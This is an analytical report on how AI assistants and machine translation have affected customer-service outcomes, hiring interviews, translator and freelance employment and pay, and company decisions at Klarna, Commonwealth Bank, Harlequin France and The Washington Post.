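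Access to the tool raised ratings by 0.04 points and shortened chats by 1.1%. The effects were small partly because agents used a suggestion in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that, for the agents who took up the tool, using it in every chat would raise ratings by 0.18 points and shorten chats by 4.1%.

Access to the tool had no clear effect on how many customers came back with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues point out that the tool didn't change what agents had the authority to do. For example, it could help an agent refuse a refund faster and more politely, but not approve one that the agent had no authority to approve.

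Gains can be larger when the work is more complicated. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,179 support agents for a business software company, where a typical chat took 40 minutes. Agents who got AI suggestions resolved 14% more problems per hour, so the company would need about 12% fewer hours to resolve the same number. Customers also wrote friendlier messages and asked for a supervisor less often. The company introduced the tool in stages, so these results come from comparing agents who had it with those who didn't yet. Such comparisons are usually less reliable than random assignment.

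Most of the gain went to beginners. With AI, agents with two months' experience did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no AI. The most skilled agents gained little, as one would expect if the suggestions were better than a beginner's work but no better than an expert's.

At Alibaba, the tool may even have made the best agents worse. Ni and colleagues sorted agents into fifths by their earlier ratings. Access to the tool appeared to raise ratings by 0.81 points for the bottom fifth and lower them by 0.28 points for the top fifth.

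These estimates are probably too large. Agents with unusually low ratings in one month tend to do better in the next, and agents with unusually high ratings tend to do worse, whatever tools they have. Comparing each fifth with similar agents who had no access should remove this effect, but the estimates for the five groups average about 0.16 points when weighted equally, well above the 0.04 for all agents together.

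Repeat contacts for the top fifth of agents rose by 0.9 percentage points. This is better evidence that they got worse, because agents weren't sorted by this measure. Ni and colleagues suggest that top agents with the tool spent more time on other customers' chats and took longer to return. The top fifth used the AI's suggestions less than the bottom fifth did, so blind trust in the AI is an unlikely explanation.

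Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas ran a year-long experiment with 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations. The company gave agents access to AI suggestions on different dates, and the appendix to *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* describes a check that the timing was random. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, agents with the suggestions replied 22% faster and with more empathy. But the suggestions barely improved the mood of customers who were complaining again about the same problem, such as failed deliveries, because better messages didn't fix the problem itself.

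They also found that a very fast reply could backfire when an agent took over from a chatbot that had failed a customer, because it made the customer suspect that they were still talking to a bot. Slower replies improved customers' mood. An AI system can therefore make the person who takes over less effective, even if that person does everything right.

### Job interviews by AI

In one large experiment, AI conducted entire job interviews better than human recruiters did. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the experiment, which was run with a recruitment company that received about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The company randomly assigned applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter, by an AI voice agent or by whichever of the two they chose. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and decided whom to hire.

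Of the applicants assigned to an AI interviewer, 9.73% got a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human one. The AI group was also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to start one and stay for at least a month. These figures include the 5% who ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI and the 7% whose interviews had technical problems.

Among the people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to be in the job a month later. This suggests that the recruiters hadn't made more offers by lowering their standards, as they might have if AI interviews made weak applicants look good. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. A review of AI recruitment, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), calls the productivity result narrower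 than the others and warns against applying the experiment's results to AI that makes hiring decisions itself. After finishing the study, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment company.

AI probably did well because it was consistent. The company gave AI and human interviewers the same list of topics, and AI covered more of them on average. Its interviews also contained more of the kinds of conversation that had led to offers in human interviews. The human recruiters varied in how they ran interviews and were not an ideal standard.

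Some of this improvement required extra checking. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews as human ones. Recruiters have to read or listen to an AI interview, but they already know most of what was said in an interview they conducted themselves.

### When people cooperate with an AI

The AI interviewer said at the start of the call that it was an AI, and 78% of the applicants who had a choice still chose it. Disclosure reduced sales, however, in a 2019 experiment by Luo and colleagues, which Choi and colleagues describe. AI callers were as good as proficient human callers at selling loan renewals, but their success rate fell by 80% if they began by saying that they were AI.

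One difference between job interviews and debt collection is that applicants want the conversation to go well, while borrowers who are behind on their payments would rather not have it. Applicants will answer an AI's questions if that might get them a job, but a collection call works only if the borrower feels some pressure to pay. A firm should therefore be more cautious about using AI to persuade people than about using it to collect information they want to give.

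Better models will probably solve more of the technical problems that Taobao's workers had to take over, but they may not solve the problem of borrowers making weak promises to AI callers. Choi and colleagues suggest that if borrowers care whether the caller is human, an AI that perfectly imitates one could make things worse, because borrowers might assume every caller is an AI and cooperate less with all of them.

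AI handles harder tasks in newer trials. *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments*, a trial registered to run from March to October 2026, compares AI with human service workers on inquiries that combine different demands, with hired students playing the customers. In *When AI Decides*, Fang, Yuan and Zhang describe an experiment in which AI offered some of nearly a million customers a partial refund without requiring a return. Customers will probably be happy with a refund whether or not they deserved it, so the firm would also have to count the money it refunded by mistake.

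### What a shorter or narrower trial would have missed

A lender that judged its AI callers after five days would probably reject them, because they had collected a quarter less than people. If people took over on day 6 and the lender waited until day 30, the difference would be less than one point, and the lender might conclude that AI had done no harm. Neither measure would count the payments that borrowers missed later, and measuring the original debt after a year wouldn't count them either. A lender would need to follow about 7,000 borrowers in each group until their next payment was due to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed payments from 60% to 62.3%.

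Five-day results also made improvements in the AI look more valuable than they were. The lender upgraded its AI callers several times during the study, and one later version collected 3 percentage points more by day 5 than the oldest version. But human callers collected less on day 6, because the better AI had already collected from the remaining borrowers who were easiest to persuade. By the end of that day, most of the gain had disappeared, and the rest was too small to distinguish from chance.

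On Taobao, a manager who looked only at speed and the average rating for all chats would have seen a modest success. Repeat contacts wouldn't have raised much concern either. The main analysis estimated that they rose by 2.3 percentage points on the AI's chats, but the plausible range was from a small decrease to an increase of about 5 points. When Wang and colleagues analysed the same data by hour instead of by day, the increase was statistically significant. The lack of a significant change in the main analysis was therefore weak evidence that AI solved as many problems as people did.

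Repeat contacts can also miss failures if customers give up, and only 17% of customers left a rating. A drop in later purchases would be better evidence of lost goodwill, but it might take months to appear. After Alibaba gave the AI to every worker on 1 September, it had no comparison group without AI.

None of these measures would reliably reveal a serious error that the customer didn't notice. The AI system on Taobao handled roughly 11,000 chats during the trial, so if it gave costly wrong advice in one chat in a thousand, about 11 customers would have received it.

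## Employment, pay and freelance-market data

Employment records and freelance platforms cover whole trades for years, while a field experiment follows one firm for a few weeks or months. Researchers can use this broader data to see whether buyers kept hiring experts once a cheaper but weaker alternative was available.

Translation has the longest record. Google launched Translate in 2006 and released it as an app in 2010, when its translations were often clumsy or wrong. *Not lost in translation*, an OECD working paper on job adverts from 2015 to 2019, still warns of "persisting low levels of accuracy and quality" in machine output. If demand for translators fell in those years, it probably wasn't because machines had caught up with experts.

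### Google Translate and translator jobs

*Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) reports that translators did worse in the parts of the US where people took up Google Translate most. The underlying paper covers 695 local labour markets after 2010 and measures the use of machine translation by web search interest in Google Translate in each area.

According to Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a summary of the research, each 1% increase in the use of machine translation lowered the growth of translator employment by 0.7 percentage points. Frey estimates that the US added about 28,000 fewer translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than it otherwise would have. Most of these jobs were never created, rather than lost, and they would have added more than a third to the country's roughly 78,300 interpreter and translator jobs in 2023.

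A simple comparison of cities could understate or overstate Google Translate's effect on translator jobs. Immigrants search for Google Translate and also need interpreters, so immigration would hide some of the job losses. But a town that loses its translators for some other reason might use Google Translate more because it has nobody to hire. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how much an area uses Google Translate but has no other effect on its translator jobs. If areas with more of this factor have fewer translator jobs, Google Translate is the likely cause, though data alone can't prove that the factor has no other effect. They also ran placebo regressions, which look for the same pattern where Google Translate could not have caused it, and these supported the main result.

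A harder problem is that clients can buy written translation from anywhere. If a company in Ohio replaces a translator in Oregon with Google Translate, the comparison records more use of Google Translate in Ohio and a lost job in Oregon. It therefore mostly detects losses of local work and could miss much of the rest. The 28,000 figure also depends on what would have happened without Google Translate, and comparing areas that all had it can't fully show that.

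In *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?*, Gomes reports objections from Gabriel Fairman, founder of the translation software company wxrks. Fairman points out that large companies buy translation through long-term contracts, so public interest in Google Translate is a poor measure of what they do. This is fair, although random error in such a measure usually makes an effect look smaller than it is. Fairman also argues that agencies rarely advertise for translators, so fewer adverts need not mean fewer jobs. But Coconote lists the American Community Survey, a large household survey, among the sources, so the estimate for translator jobs doesn't have to depend on adverts. Fairman's suggestion that some of the jobs moved abroad is harder to rule out.

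Frey and Llanos-Paredes used job adverts to measure demand for language skills in jobs other than translation. In areas that used machine translation heavily, fewer employers asked for Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese. The declines were smaller in IT and engineering. If an employer stops asking for a Spanish-speaking receptionist because staff can use an app, it has decided that the app is good enough for that job, though it may still hire a professional to translate contracts.

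### US jobs and pay

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates how many interpreters and translators are employed in the US each May. The first two figures below come from *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007* and its May 2011 edition. WageDex's *Interpreters and Translators Salary* republishes the later ones.

| Period | Employees at start | Employees at end | Average change per year |
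|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2011 | 33,680 | 47,950 | +9% |
| 2011–2019 | 47,950 | 58,870 | +3% |
| 2019–2021 | 58,870 | 52,170 | −6% |
| 2021–2025 | 52,170 | 52,060 | 0% |

Growth slowed after the app came out, which fits Frey and Llanos-Paredes's result. But the number of employees fell before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and has hardly changed since. The pandemic could instead explain the drop, because it closed conferences and courtrooms. BLS also changed its estimation method in 2021, which may account for some of the drop. Each estimate pools about three years of survey answers, so a recent decline would appear slowly.

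Freelancers have probably done worse than employees. Another BLS count, which includes the self-employed, was 78,300 in 2023, of whom 32% were self-employed, according to the trade publication Slator. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* gives 73,900 for 2025, of whom 28% were self-employed. There were therefore about 53,000 employees in both years, while the number of self-employed fell from about 25,000 to 21,000. A firm that wants to buy less translation can stop sending work to a freelancer without laying anyone off.

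All these counts combine translators with interpreters, who work with speech and have been harder to replace with AI. If half the employees in 2019 were interpreters and their number stayed the same, the overall decline of 12% by 2025 would mean that the number of translators fell by 23%.

Pay has also fallen after inflation. According to WageDex, the median wage of interpreters and translators rose by 16.1% between 2019 and 2025, compared with 24.5% for the typical occupation. US consumer prices rose by about a quarter, so their median wage bought about 7% less in 2025 than in 2019.

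The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026) reports that translators' share of US employment is almost 20% below its peak, and that their typical pay is now consistently below the average for the whole economy for the first time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts their median wage at $60,170 in May 2025, above the $50,980 median for all workers. Both can be true because high earners pull the average for the whole economy far above the median.

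BLS did not anticipate the decline. Slator reported that it once projected jobs would grow from 68,200 in 2016 to 80,300 by 2026. BLS now projects growth of only 2% between 2025 and 2035, reasoning that computers can't yet match human translators in most cases. This claim is doubtful for ordinary product and marketing text, where AI translation is already about as good as much of the human work that firms buy.

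### Translation and writing on freelance platforms

Freelance platforms record each job, so researchers can see changes within months. They can also compare freelancers on the same platform whose work AI can do and those whose work it can't.

In 2016 and 2017, Google moved Google Translate to neural networks, which improved its translations. Because Google switched languages at different times, Yilmaz and colleagues (2023), in *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, could test the effect on human translators by comparing language pairs that had switched with pairs that hadn't yet. The upgrade reduced the number of ordinary translation jobs by 13% to 20%, according to del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*. It did not affect jobs that required creative rewriting.

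Translators' earnings fell, but their prices did not change much. This matches Mussa and Rosen's model, in which the price of expert work stays the same but fewer people buy it.

The drop in ordinary translation jobs is the most convincing evidence that buyers switched from human translators to something worse. The losses followed Google's upgrades, whereas a pandemic or a recession would have affected all languages at about the same time. The upgraded system still made many mistakes that a competent translator would have avoided.

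ChatGPT reached every language and every kind of writing at once, so researchers had to compare different types of work. In *AI and Jobs* (2023), Qiao and colleagues matched translators with construction design freelancers who had been similar before ChatGPT's release, for a sample of 2,276 workers. After the release, the translators took on fewer jobs, and their earnings from translation fell by 29.7% on average. Web developers completed more jobs and earned more over the same period, so a general slump on the platform can't be the whole explanation. Demand for construction design may, however, have changed for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

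Estimates of the decline in freelance writing work vary widely. Hui, Reshef and Zhou studied employment histories on Upwork and found that, after ChatGPT came out, freelancers in writing-related work got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less, compared with freelancers in less affected occupations. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu counted job posts on a leading platform and found that posts for writing fell by 30% compared with posts for manual-intensive work, and posts for software and web development fell by 21%.

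These two results measure different things. Many job posts never lead to a hire, so losing clients who were only half serious about hiring may not reduce writers' income much. Freelancers can also leave the platform. If posts fall by 30% and the number of freelancers falls by 28%, those who remain have only about 3% fewer posts each. Liu and colleagues found in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) that both jobs and active freelancers declined in writing and translation, but jobs declined faster, so competition for the remaining ones increased.

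According to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), Teutloff and colleagues (2025) analysed about 3 million job posts and found that demand fell most for short-term work that AI can do, such as writing and translation. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimate that demand for these skills fell by 20% to 50% across online labour markets. The Financial Times reports that new translation projects on major platforms fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release. This figure has no comparison group, so it includes any general decline in online freelancing.

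Demirci and colleagues also found that the remaining jobs were more complex and paid more. This can happen without anyone getting a raise. Suppose a platform has 60 writing jobs at $50 and 40 at $200. If AI replaces half of the $50 jobs, the average pay per job rises from $110 to about $136, but writers earn $1,500 less in total.

None of these figures measures editing separately. A client who writes with ChatGPT might stop paying a copy-editor to fix grammar, or might have a greater need for one because the text contains invented facts. BLS projections for editors aren't much help either, because the earlier forecast for translators was much too optimistic. For editors, WageDex lists expected growth of 0.6% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3.1% for all occupations.

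### Whether the best freelancers were safe

*From Producing to Validating* (2026) reports that Hui and colleagues found experienced, top-rated freelancers fared no better than the rest, with some evidence that they fared worse, whereas one would expect mediocre freelancers to lose the most if AI produced only mediocre work. However, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that the effects on high-quality freelancers were not always statistically significant.

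Top-rated freelancers may lose income because clients who used to pay for excellent work decided they could manage with less, or because AI helps weaker freelancers more than strong ones. A client choosing between a top-rated writer at $80 an hour and an unknown writer who uses ChatGPT at $20 may now get similar work from both. The top-rated writer then loses income even though the client's standards haven't changed. Employment histories can't separate these explanations because they record who did the work but not how good it was.

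Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), reports that Chinese clients now choose translators with years of experience, while the cheap jobs newcomers used to learn on have become scarce or pay very little. If this is common, firms may later struggle to find experts who can check AI's work, as Catalini and colleagues expect. *From Producing to Validating* adds that falling prices push freelancers to use AI to work quickly instead of learning a skill deeply, which makes their work easier to replace.

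### Illustration and design

Clients can see most of what is wrong with a picture, so those who choose an AI picture over an illustrator's have usually accepted its faults. Falling demand for illustrators is therefore better evidence of what buyers will accept than falling demand for translators, because buyers of translations often can't read the result.

Demand for freelance image work fell after Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 appeared in 2022. Demirci and colleagues found that job posts for image creation, including graphic design and 3D modelling, fell by about 17%. Hui and colleagues found that freelancers offering design and image services lost jobs and earnings, much as writers did after ChatGPT. The early image generators often drew hands with too many fingers and could not spell, so they were clearly worse than a competent illustrator on many jobs.

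An older, weaker tool had a more limited effect. Lysyakov and Viswanathan (2023) studied a platform where designers compete in contests to produce logos and other designs for clients. When the platform introduced an automated logo maker, the tool took over many simple contests, and many lower-tier designers left. Higher-tier designers kept competing in complex contests, which the tool hardly affected. This matches the prediction from the pricing models that a cheap, low-quality option does the most harm to sellers just above it in quality.

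That study shows who left but not what happened to wages. It also shows only how the market changed after the platform itself offered the AI product. Sellers can also add AI work, as in marketplaces for stock images, where buyers pay to use existing pictures. The economists Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam studied one such marketplace after it began to accept AI-generated images. The number of images rose sharply, and AI images crowded out human-made ones. Buyers gained from the larger choice, so the losses to human sellers don't show that buyers got worse pictures. A buyer who needs a photograph of a muddy bike may find a closer match among ten times as many images, even if the average image is worse.

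Buyers of stock images also don't expect revisions to suit a brief, as they would with a commission, so AI has less to match. The results for stock images are therefore a poor guide to demand for commissioned work such as a children's book or an exploded drawing of a suspension fork.

### What post-editing pays

Translators are counted as employed in employment figures whether they translate novels or correct machine output for half the pay. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English into Czech, told the Financial Times that one big agency cut its offer from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video after switching to post-editing machine translations. Another translator, who works on legal, financial and academic texts, said agencies in her field had cut their per-word rates by about half.

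A lower rate doesn't necessarily mean lower earnings. In 2023, Lee reported that translators earned less per word from machine-assisted work but translated more words per hour, and that clients ordered more translation because it was cheaper. At $1.50 a minute, Čermoch would have to work 3.3 times as fast to earn as much as before.

Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that thorough post-editing means studying the source and the machine translation side by side. He considers it two or three times harder than translating from scratch. If checking subtitles carefully took as long as translating them, a translator paid 30% of the old rate would earn $9 an hour instead of $30.

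A post-editor can recover some of this income by skimming, which is the problem Huang and colleagues modelled. Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse post-editing work, and less skilled people are taking their place, much as sellers of good cars leave the market in Akerlof's model of used-car sales.

Pay has fallen in China as well. The media account 新浪蜂鸟 contacted four translators for an article published by Huxiu, which reports that written translation now commonly pays 150 to 200 yuan per thousand characters, down from 350 to 500. The older figure was for high-end work in 2017, so the fall for comparable work may be smaller. Since 2024, agencies have kept cutting rates by 5 to 15 yuan at a time and have begun to deduct repeated words from the total.

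According to the same article, the pandemic and the retreat of foreign companies from China contributed to the general decline, as did AI. One exception is the founder of a small translation company, whom the article calls Anna. Anna now specialises in medicine and charges direct clients up to 8,000 yuan a day for high-end interpreting. The usual day rate for interpreting in 2017 was 3,500 yuan.

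The Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and literary translators, surveyed its members and other authors in January 2024 and got 787 responses. Of the translators, 36% said they had lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. Among illustrators, the figures were 26% and 37%.

People who have lost work to AI have more reason to answer a survey about it, which probably inflates these figures. But people who have already left the profession are less likely to receive the survey, which lowers them. The answers also depend on people knowing why work disappeared. An illustrator whose regular client stops calling may blame AI when the client has run out of money, or may never learn that the client now uses Midjourney. The survey is better evidence that many translators had lost income by early 2024 than of the exact share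 who lost it to AI.

### Other reasons for demand to fall

Suppose a translation agency used to pay its translators for 1,000 hours a year to produce 100 manuals, and now pays them for 600 hours. This 40% fall could have several causes.

| What happened | Quality of the manuals |
|---|---|
| Clients accept raw AI output for 40 manuals | Probably lower |
| Post-editors bring all 100 up to the old standard in six hours each | The same |
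| Clients export to fewer countries and need only 60 manuals | The same |
| The agency sends 40 manuals to translators abroad | Lower, the same or higher |
| Clients' own bilingual staff correct AI drafts of 40 manuals | Lower, the same or higher |

Only the first cause clearly involves buyers accepting lower quality, and even there AI may be as good as the translator it replaced, whose work may never have been expert quality. Many freelancers on platforms are beginners, so a fall in demand for freelancers isn't necessarily a fall in demand for experts.

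The better studies make some of these explanations less likely. A general fall in exports can't easily explain why translators lost work when Google upgraded their languages. Offshoring is also a weak explanation for lost work on platforms that already let clients hire from almost anywhere. Both remain plausible causes of part of the decline in US employment.

The explanation that AI makes translators faster is harder to dismiss. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (Fan Wenyang, 2026) cites a 2026 report on the Chinese translation industry, according to which companies deliver about 40% of translation tasks as post-edited machine output and 99.1% of professional translators work with AI or other translation technology. If translators correct the drafts properly, clients get the same quality as before from fewer hours of human work. But post-editing should reduce the hours and pay per job more than the number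 of jobs, so it explains falling rates better than the disappearance of 13% to 20% of ordinary translation jobs from a platform.

Companies deliver nearly 30% of tasks using technology alone, according to the same industry report, which is more direct evidence of what buyers accept. Some of these translations replaced human ones, and others probably wouldn't have existed without AI. The Chinese industry's output fell in 2025, but the official figure leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation, and some of the revenue may have moved to them. The number of people working in translation still grew by 0.9% a year, to about 6.9 million. Peng Tianyang, the dean of a Beijing translation school who presented the figures, said that no reputable publisher would print an unedited machine translation.

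A falling price is also an unreliable sign of falling quality. If AI makes post-editors twice as fast and competition passes the whole saving on to clients, the rate per word halves with no loss of quality. But if the rate halves and careful work takes just as long, the translator has to accept half the income, check less or leave. A rate cut therefore suggests lower quality only when it is larger than the real saving in time, but agencies that set rates by the word don't have to measure how long a proper check takes.

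The losses since ChatGPT are larger than those after Google's upgrade, but they are harder to interpret because AI has improved so much that many buyers may now be getting work as good as before.

A purchase also doesn't show that the buyer knew the quality was lower. The Financial Times reports that more companies are dropping post-editing because they are increasingly satisfied with unedited machine translation. Some may have tested it and found that the errors cost less than the editor. But a company that can't read the translations and no longer pays anyone who can would be satisfied even if the errors cost more than the editor, at least until a customer complained.

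## Companies that adopted, revised or reversed

Market data rarely show why a buyer switched to AI. A few companies have explained their decisions in public, usually when announcing a success or apologising for a mistake. Their accounts give some idea of what standard they set, who checked whether it was met, and who bore the consequences when they got it wrong.

### Klarna's customer service

Klarna is a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments. In February 2024, it announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's models had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. According to the press release, reprinted in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, and customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. Repeat inquiries fell by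 25%, and customers resolved their problems in less than 2 minutes instead of 11.

In an interview that year, Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, Klarna's chief executive said that customers had to be at least as satisfied with the AI as with human agents. Some of Klarna's early evidence came from a bug that left customers in a few thousand chats unable to tell they were talking to AI. Staff read the transcripts and thought the AI had done well. Klarna did all this measuring itself, and Sequoia owned shares in both Klarna and OpenAI.

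Klarna's human agents weren't a very high standard for the AI to meet. March (2025) reports in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that Klarna had bought much of its customer service from outsourcing firms, whose agents Siemiatkowski later described as having "limited product knowledge". Siemiatkowski also told Sequoia Capital that some of the manuals Klarna gave its agents had been poor, and that improving them had helped both the agents and the AI. Klarna might have made part of the improvement without AI, by improving the manuals.

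The drop from 11 minutes to 2 mostly reflects shorter waits. If it would take 700 agents to handle 2.3 million chats a month, each would handle about 3,300. In a 160-hour month, that leaves just under 3 minutes per chat. Customers waited much longer than that because agents often handled several chats at once, as Siemiatkowski explained.

Siemiatkowski put the gain in profit at about $40 million a year, which is roughly $1.45 per chat if the assistant kept up its first month's pace. Losses from worse service would cancel that gain if they averaged more than about $1.45 per chat, for instance if more than one chat in a hundred drove away a customer worth $145. A satisfaction score after one month can't rule out losses that large.

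Staff also had a reason to favour AI. Fortune (2024) reported in December that Siemiatkowski had promised employees part of the productivity gains as faster pay rises. Klarna said it had by then hired nobody for a year.

In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". Ivanova (2025) reports in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that Klarna was recruiting so that customers could always reach a person. But Klarna claimed in its first-quarter results that customer satisfaction had not dropped after it introduced the assistant.

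Both statements can be true if AI did well on easy questions and badly on hard ones. Siemiatkowski said AI often handles basic tasks, such as checking the status of a payment, more efficiently than people, while customers with complex problems tend to be happier with a skilled agent. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained that the assistant gave generic answers and struggled with more complicated questions. If most questions are simple, the average score can stay about the same even when customers with complex problems get worse service.

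The problem with Klarna's AI assistant seems to have been unhelpful answers more than false ones. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested it in 2024, found that it repeated the documentation and quickly passed him to a person. He called it underwhelming but praised it for not making things up.

The reversal was much smaller than the headlines suggested. When Siemiatkowski announced it, Klarna had two new freelance agents and a pilot scheme that would let people choose their own hours. A spokesperson told Ivanova that, apart from these freelancers, Klarna still wouldn't replace employees who left, and that "we're very much still AI-first". In September 2025, Siemiatkowski said Klarna had "over indexed" on cutting costs and had spent six months correcting course, according to Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025). At the time, the company had just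 over two dozen job openings in total.

Meanwhile, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 800 agents in May 2025 and 853 in November, when Siemiatkowski put the total saving at $60 million. Klarna's spending on customer service and operations still rose, from $42 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $50 million a year later. Leggett called Klarna "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment" and wondered whether it had talked up the savings before listing its shares in September. But the number of active users grew by 32% over the same year, so spending per active user fell by about 10%, which makes the rise in total spending poor evidence that the assistant failed.

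In early 2026, Klarna reported that its headcount had fallen by 49% since 2022 while its revenue had grown by 104%, and credited AI. These figures are weak evidence about customer service, because Klarna's headcount never included agents employed by outsourcing firms. Siemiatkowski had said in 2024 that, as far as he knew, none of those agents had lost their jobs, since the outsourcing firms had plenty of other clients, but he was not in a good position to know.

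Klarna was still expanding its use of AI in late 2026, but it launched its newest assistant more cautiously than its 2024 one. On 17 November it gave a small group of users a tool for shopping, bookings and returns, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*. The 2024 assistant was available in 23 markets within a month. Caution makes more sense for the new tool because a wrong booking harms a customer more than a generic answer does.

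### Commonwealth Bank's call centre

In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced an AI voice bot to sort incoming calls. In late July it decided, based on the number of calls, that it no longer needed 45 customer service staff, and announced this publicly. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, ITPro reports.

The bank's employees disagreed. According to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, calls were rising, and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank withdrew the cuts after a review, which lasted three weeks according to iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*.

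The bank told Information Age that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", and apologised to the staff. The staff could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or still take redundancy. The union says management admitted it had not properly considered that calls would keep rising for months.

Even the bank's own figure looks too small to justify the cuts. At ten minutes each, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, the work of nine people on a 37.5-hour week. Calls would have to last about 50 minutes each to occupy 45 people. The bot may also have shortened the remaining calls by sending customers to the right team, but that effect would have had to be large to make up the difference.

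The bot may still have prevented some calls. Suppose customers made 48,000 calls a week before the bank introduced it and 50,000 afterwards, but would have made 52,000 without it. The bot would then have prevented 2,000 calls a week, even though staff were busier than before. The bank's mistake would be to cut jobs based on the calls prevented instead of the calls that remained.

Neither side's account of the dispute includes a measure of service quality, so it is unclear from this evidence whether the bot served callers well. The 45 employees suffered most of the known harm, because they spent several weeks expecting to lose their jobs. Some had worked at the bank for decades. Customers may also have waited longer on the phone.

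The bank withdrew the job cuts but kept its plans for AI. In July 2026 it was extending an AI agent that directs customers to the right support (iTnews, *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*). By the union's count, it had cut more than 1,000 jobs that year by September, many of them in technology (Information Age, *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts*, 2026). The bank said more than 500 of the people affected had moved into other roles.

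Executives may eventually bear some of the cost of bad decisions about AI. Ahead of a November 2026 parliamentary hearing with the heads of Australia's four biggest banks, committee chair Ed Husic questioned whether directors' insurance would cover boards that adopt AI without thinking through the consequences (The Queenslander, *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts*, 2026).

### Harlequin France's novels

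Harlequin France publishes cheap romance novels, mostly translated from English, and belongs to HarperCollins. In December 2025, the French association of literary translators, ATLF, and a campaign group called En chair et en os accused it of abandoning human translation. They said Harlequin had phoned dozens of its regular translators to tell them their current contracts would be their last. An outside agency, Fluent Planet, would run the novels through translation software and hire freelancers to post-edit the results.

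HarperCollins France told Publishers Weekly that it was "conducting tests" with Fluent Planet. It said that Fluent Planet used experienced translators who did part of their work with AI tools, and that no Harlequin collection had been translated by AI alone.

The two accounts are partly compatible. A novel that a freelancer has post-edited was not translated by AI alone, and that freelancer can be an experienced translator. The two sides disagree mainly about scale, since the translators describe a switch under way, collection by collection, while the publisher describes a trial. If the phone calls happened as the translators say, Harlequin was ending its arrangements with many of them before it had finished testing the replacement.

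Neither statement includes a measure of quality. The translators accuse Harlequin of a "good enough" approach that cheats readers, but they cite no bad translations. The publisher's reasons are commercial. Its sales in France have been falling for years, and it wants to keep publishing as many titles as possible at a very low price, such as €4.99 for its Azur series.

A hypothetical example shows why a publisher of cheap novels might be tempted to use post-edited machine translation. Suppose a human translation costs €3,000, post-editing costs half as much, and a €5 novel sells 3,000 copies. Post-editing saves €1,500, or 50 cents a copy. If the publisher keeps €2 from each copy before paying for the translation, it comes out ahead unless worse prose loses it more than 750 sales, a quarter of the total. For a bestseller that sells 100,000 copies, losing just 0.75% of sales would cancel the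 same saving.

Romance readers who buy several books a month may notice a decline in quality and stop buying, so Harlequin risks losing more repeat business than the maker of a fork manual does. But Harlequin's sales were falling anyway, so it would struggle to tell how much of any further fall the translations caused.

Harlequin's translators are self-employed authors, so the company was able to stop working with them without notice or redundancy pay, even after 20 years, and they have no right to unemployment benefit. Fluent Planet offered some of them the chance of lower-paid work, with no guarantee, and many refused. If the best translators are among those who refused, the post-edited novels will be worse than a test with experienced post-editors would suggest.

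### The Washington Post's podcasts

In December 2025, The Washington Post added podcasts to its app in which AI voices discuss news stories chosen to suit each listener. The paper had checked the AI's work against its own standards before the launch, and most of it had failed. Journalists at the paper soon found misattributed and invented quotations, according to the news site Semafor.

Semafor also reported that the Post had tested the scripts in three rounds before the launch. Depending on the round, between 68% and 84% of them did not meet the paper's standards for publication. The reviewers thought further small changes to the AI's instructions were unlikely to help much. The product team recommended launching anyway and fixing the remaining problems later.

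The 68% failure rate means that the Post accepted podcasts at a far lower standard than it used in its own tests, which makes this an unusually clear case of deployment pressure. The rate doesn't show how many scripts contained serious errors, because a script could fail for an invented quotation or for something much less important.

The podcasts are also hard to edit. Each personalised version reaches only a few people, so checking it protects fewer people than checking an article before publication. Paying an editor to listen to every podcast would cost far more than most listeners are worth to the paper.

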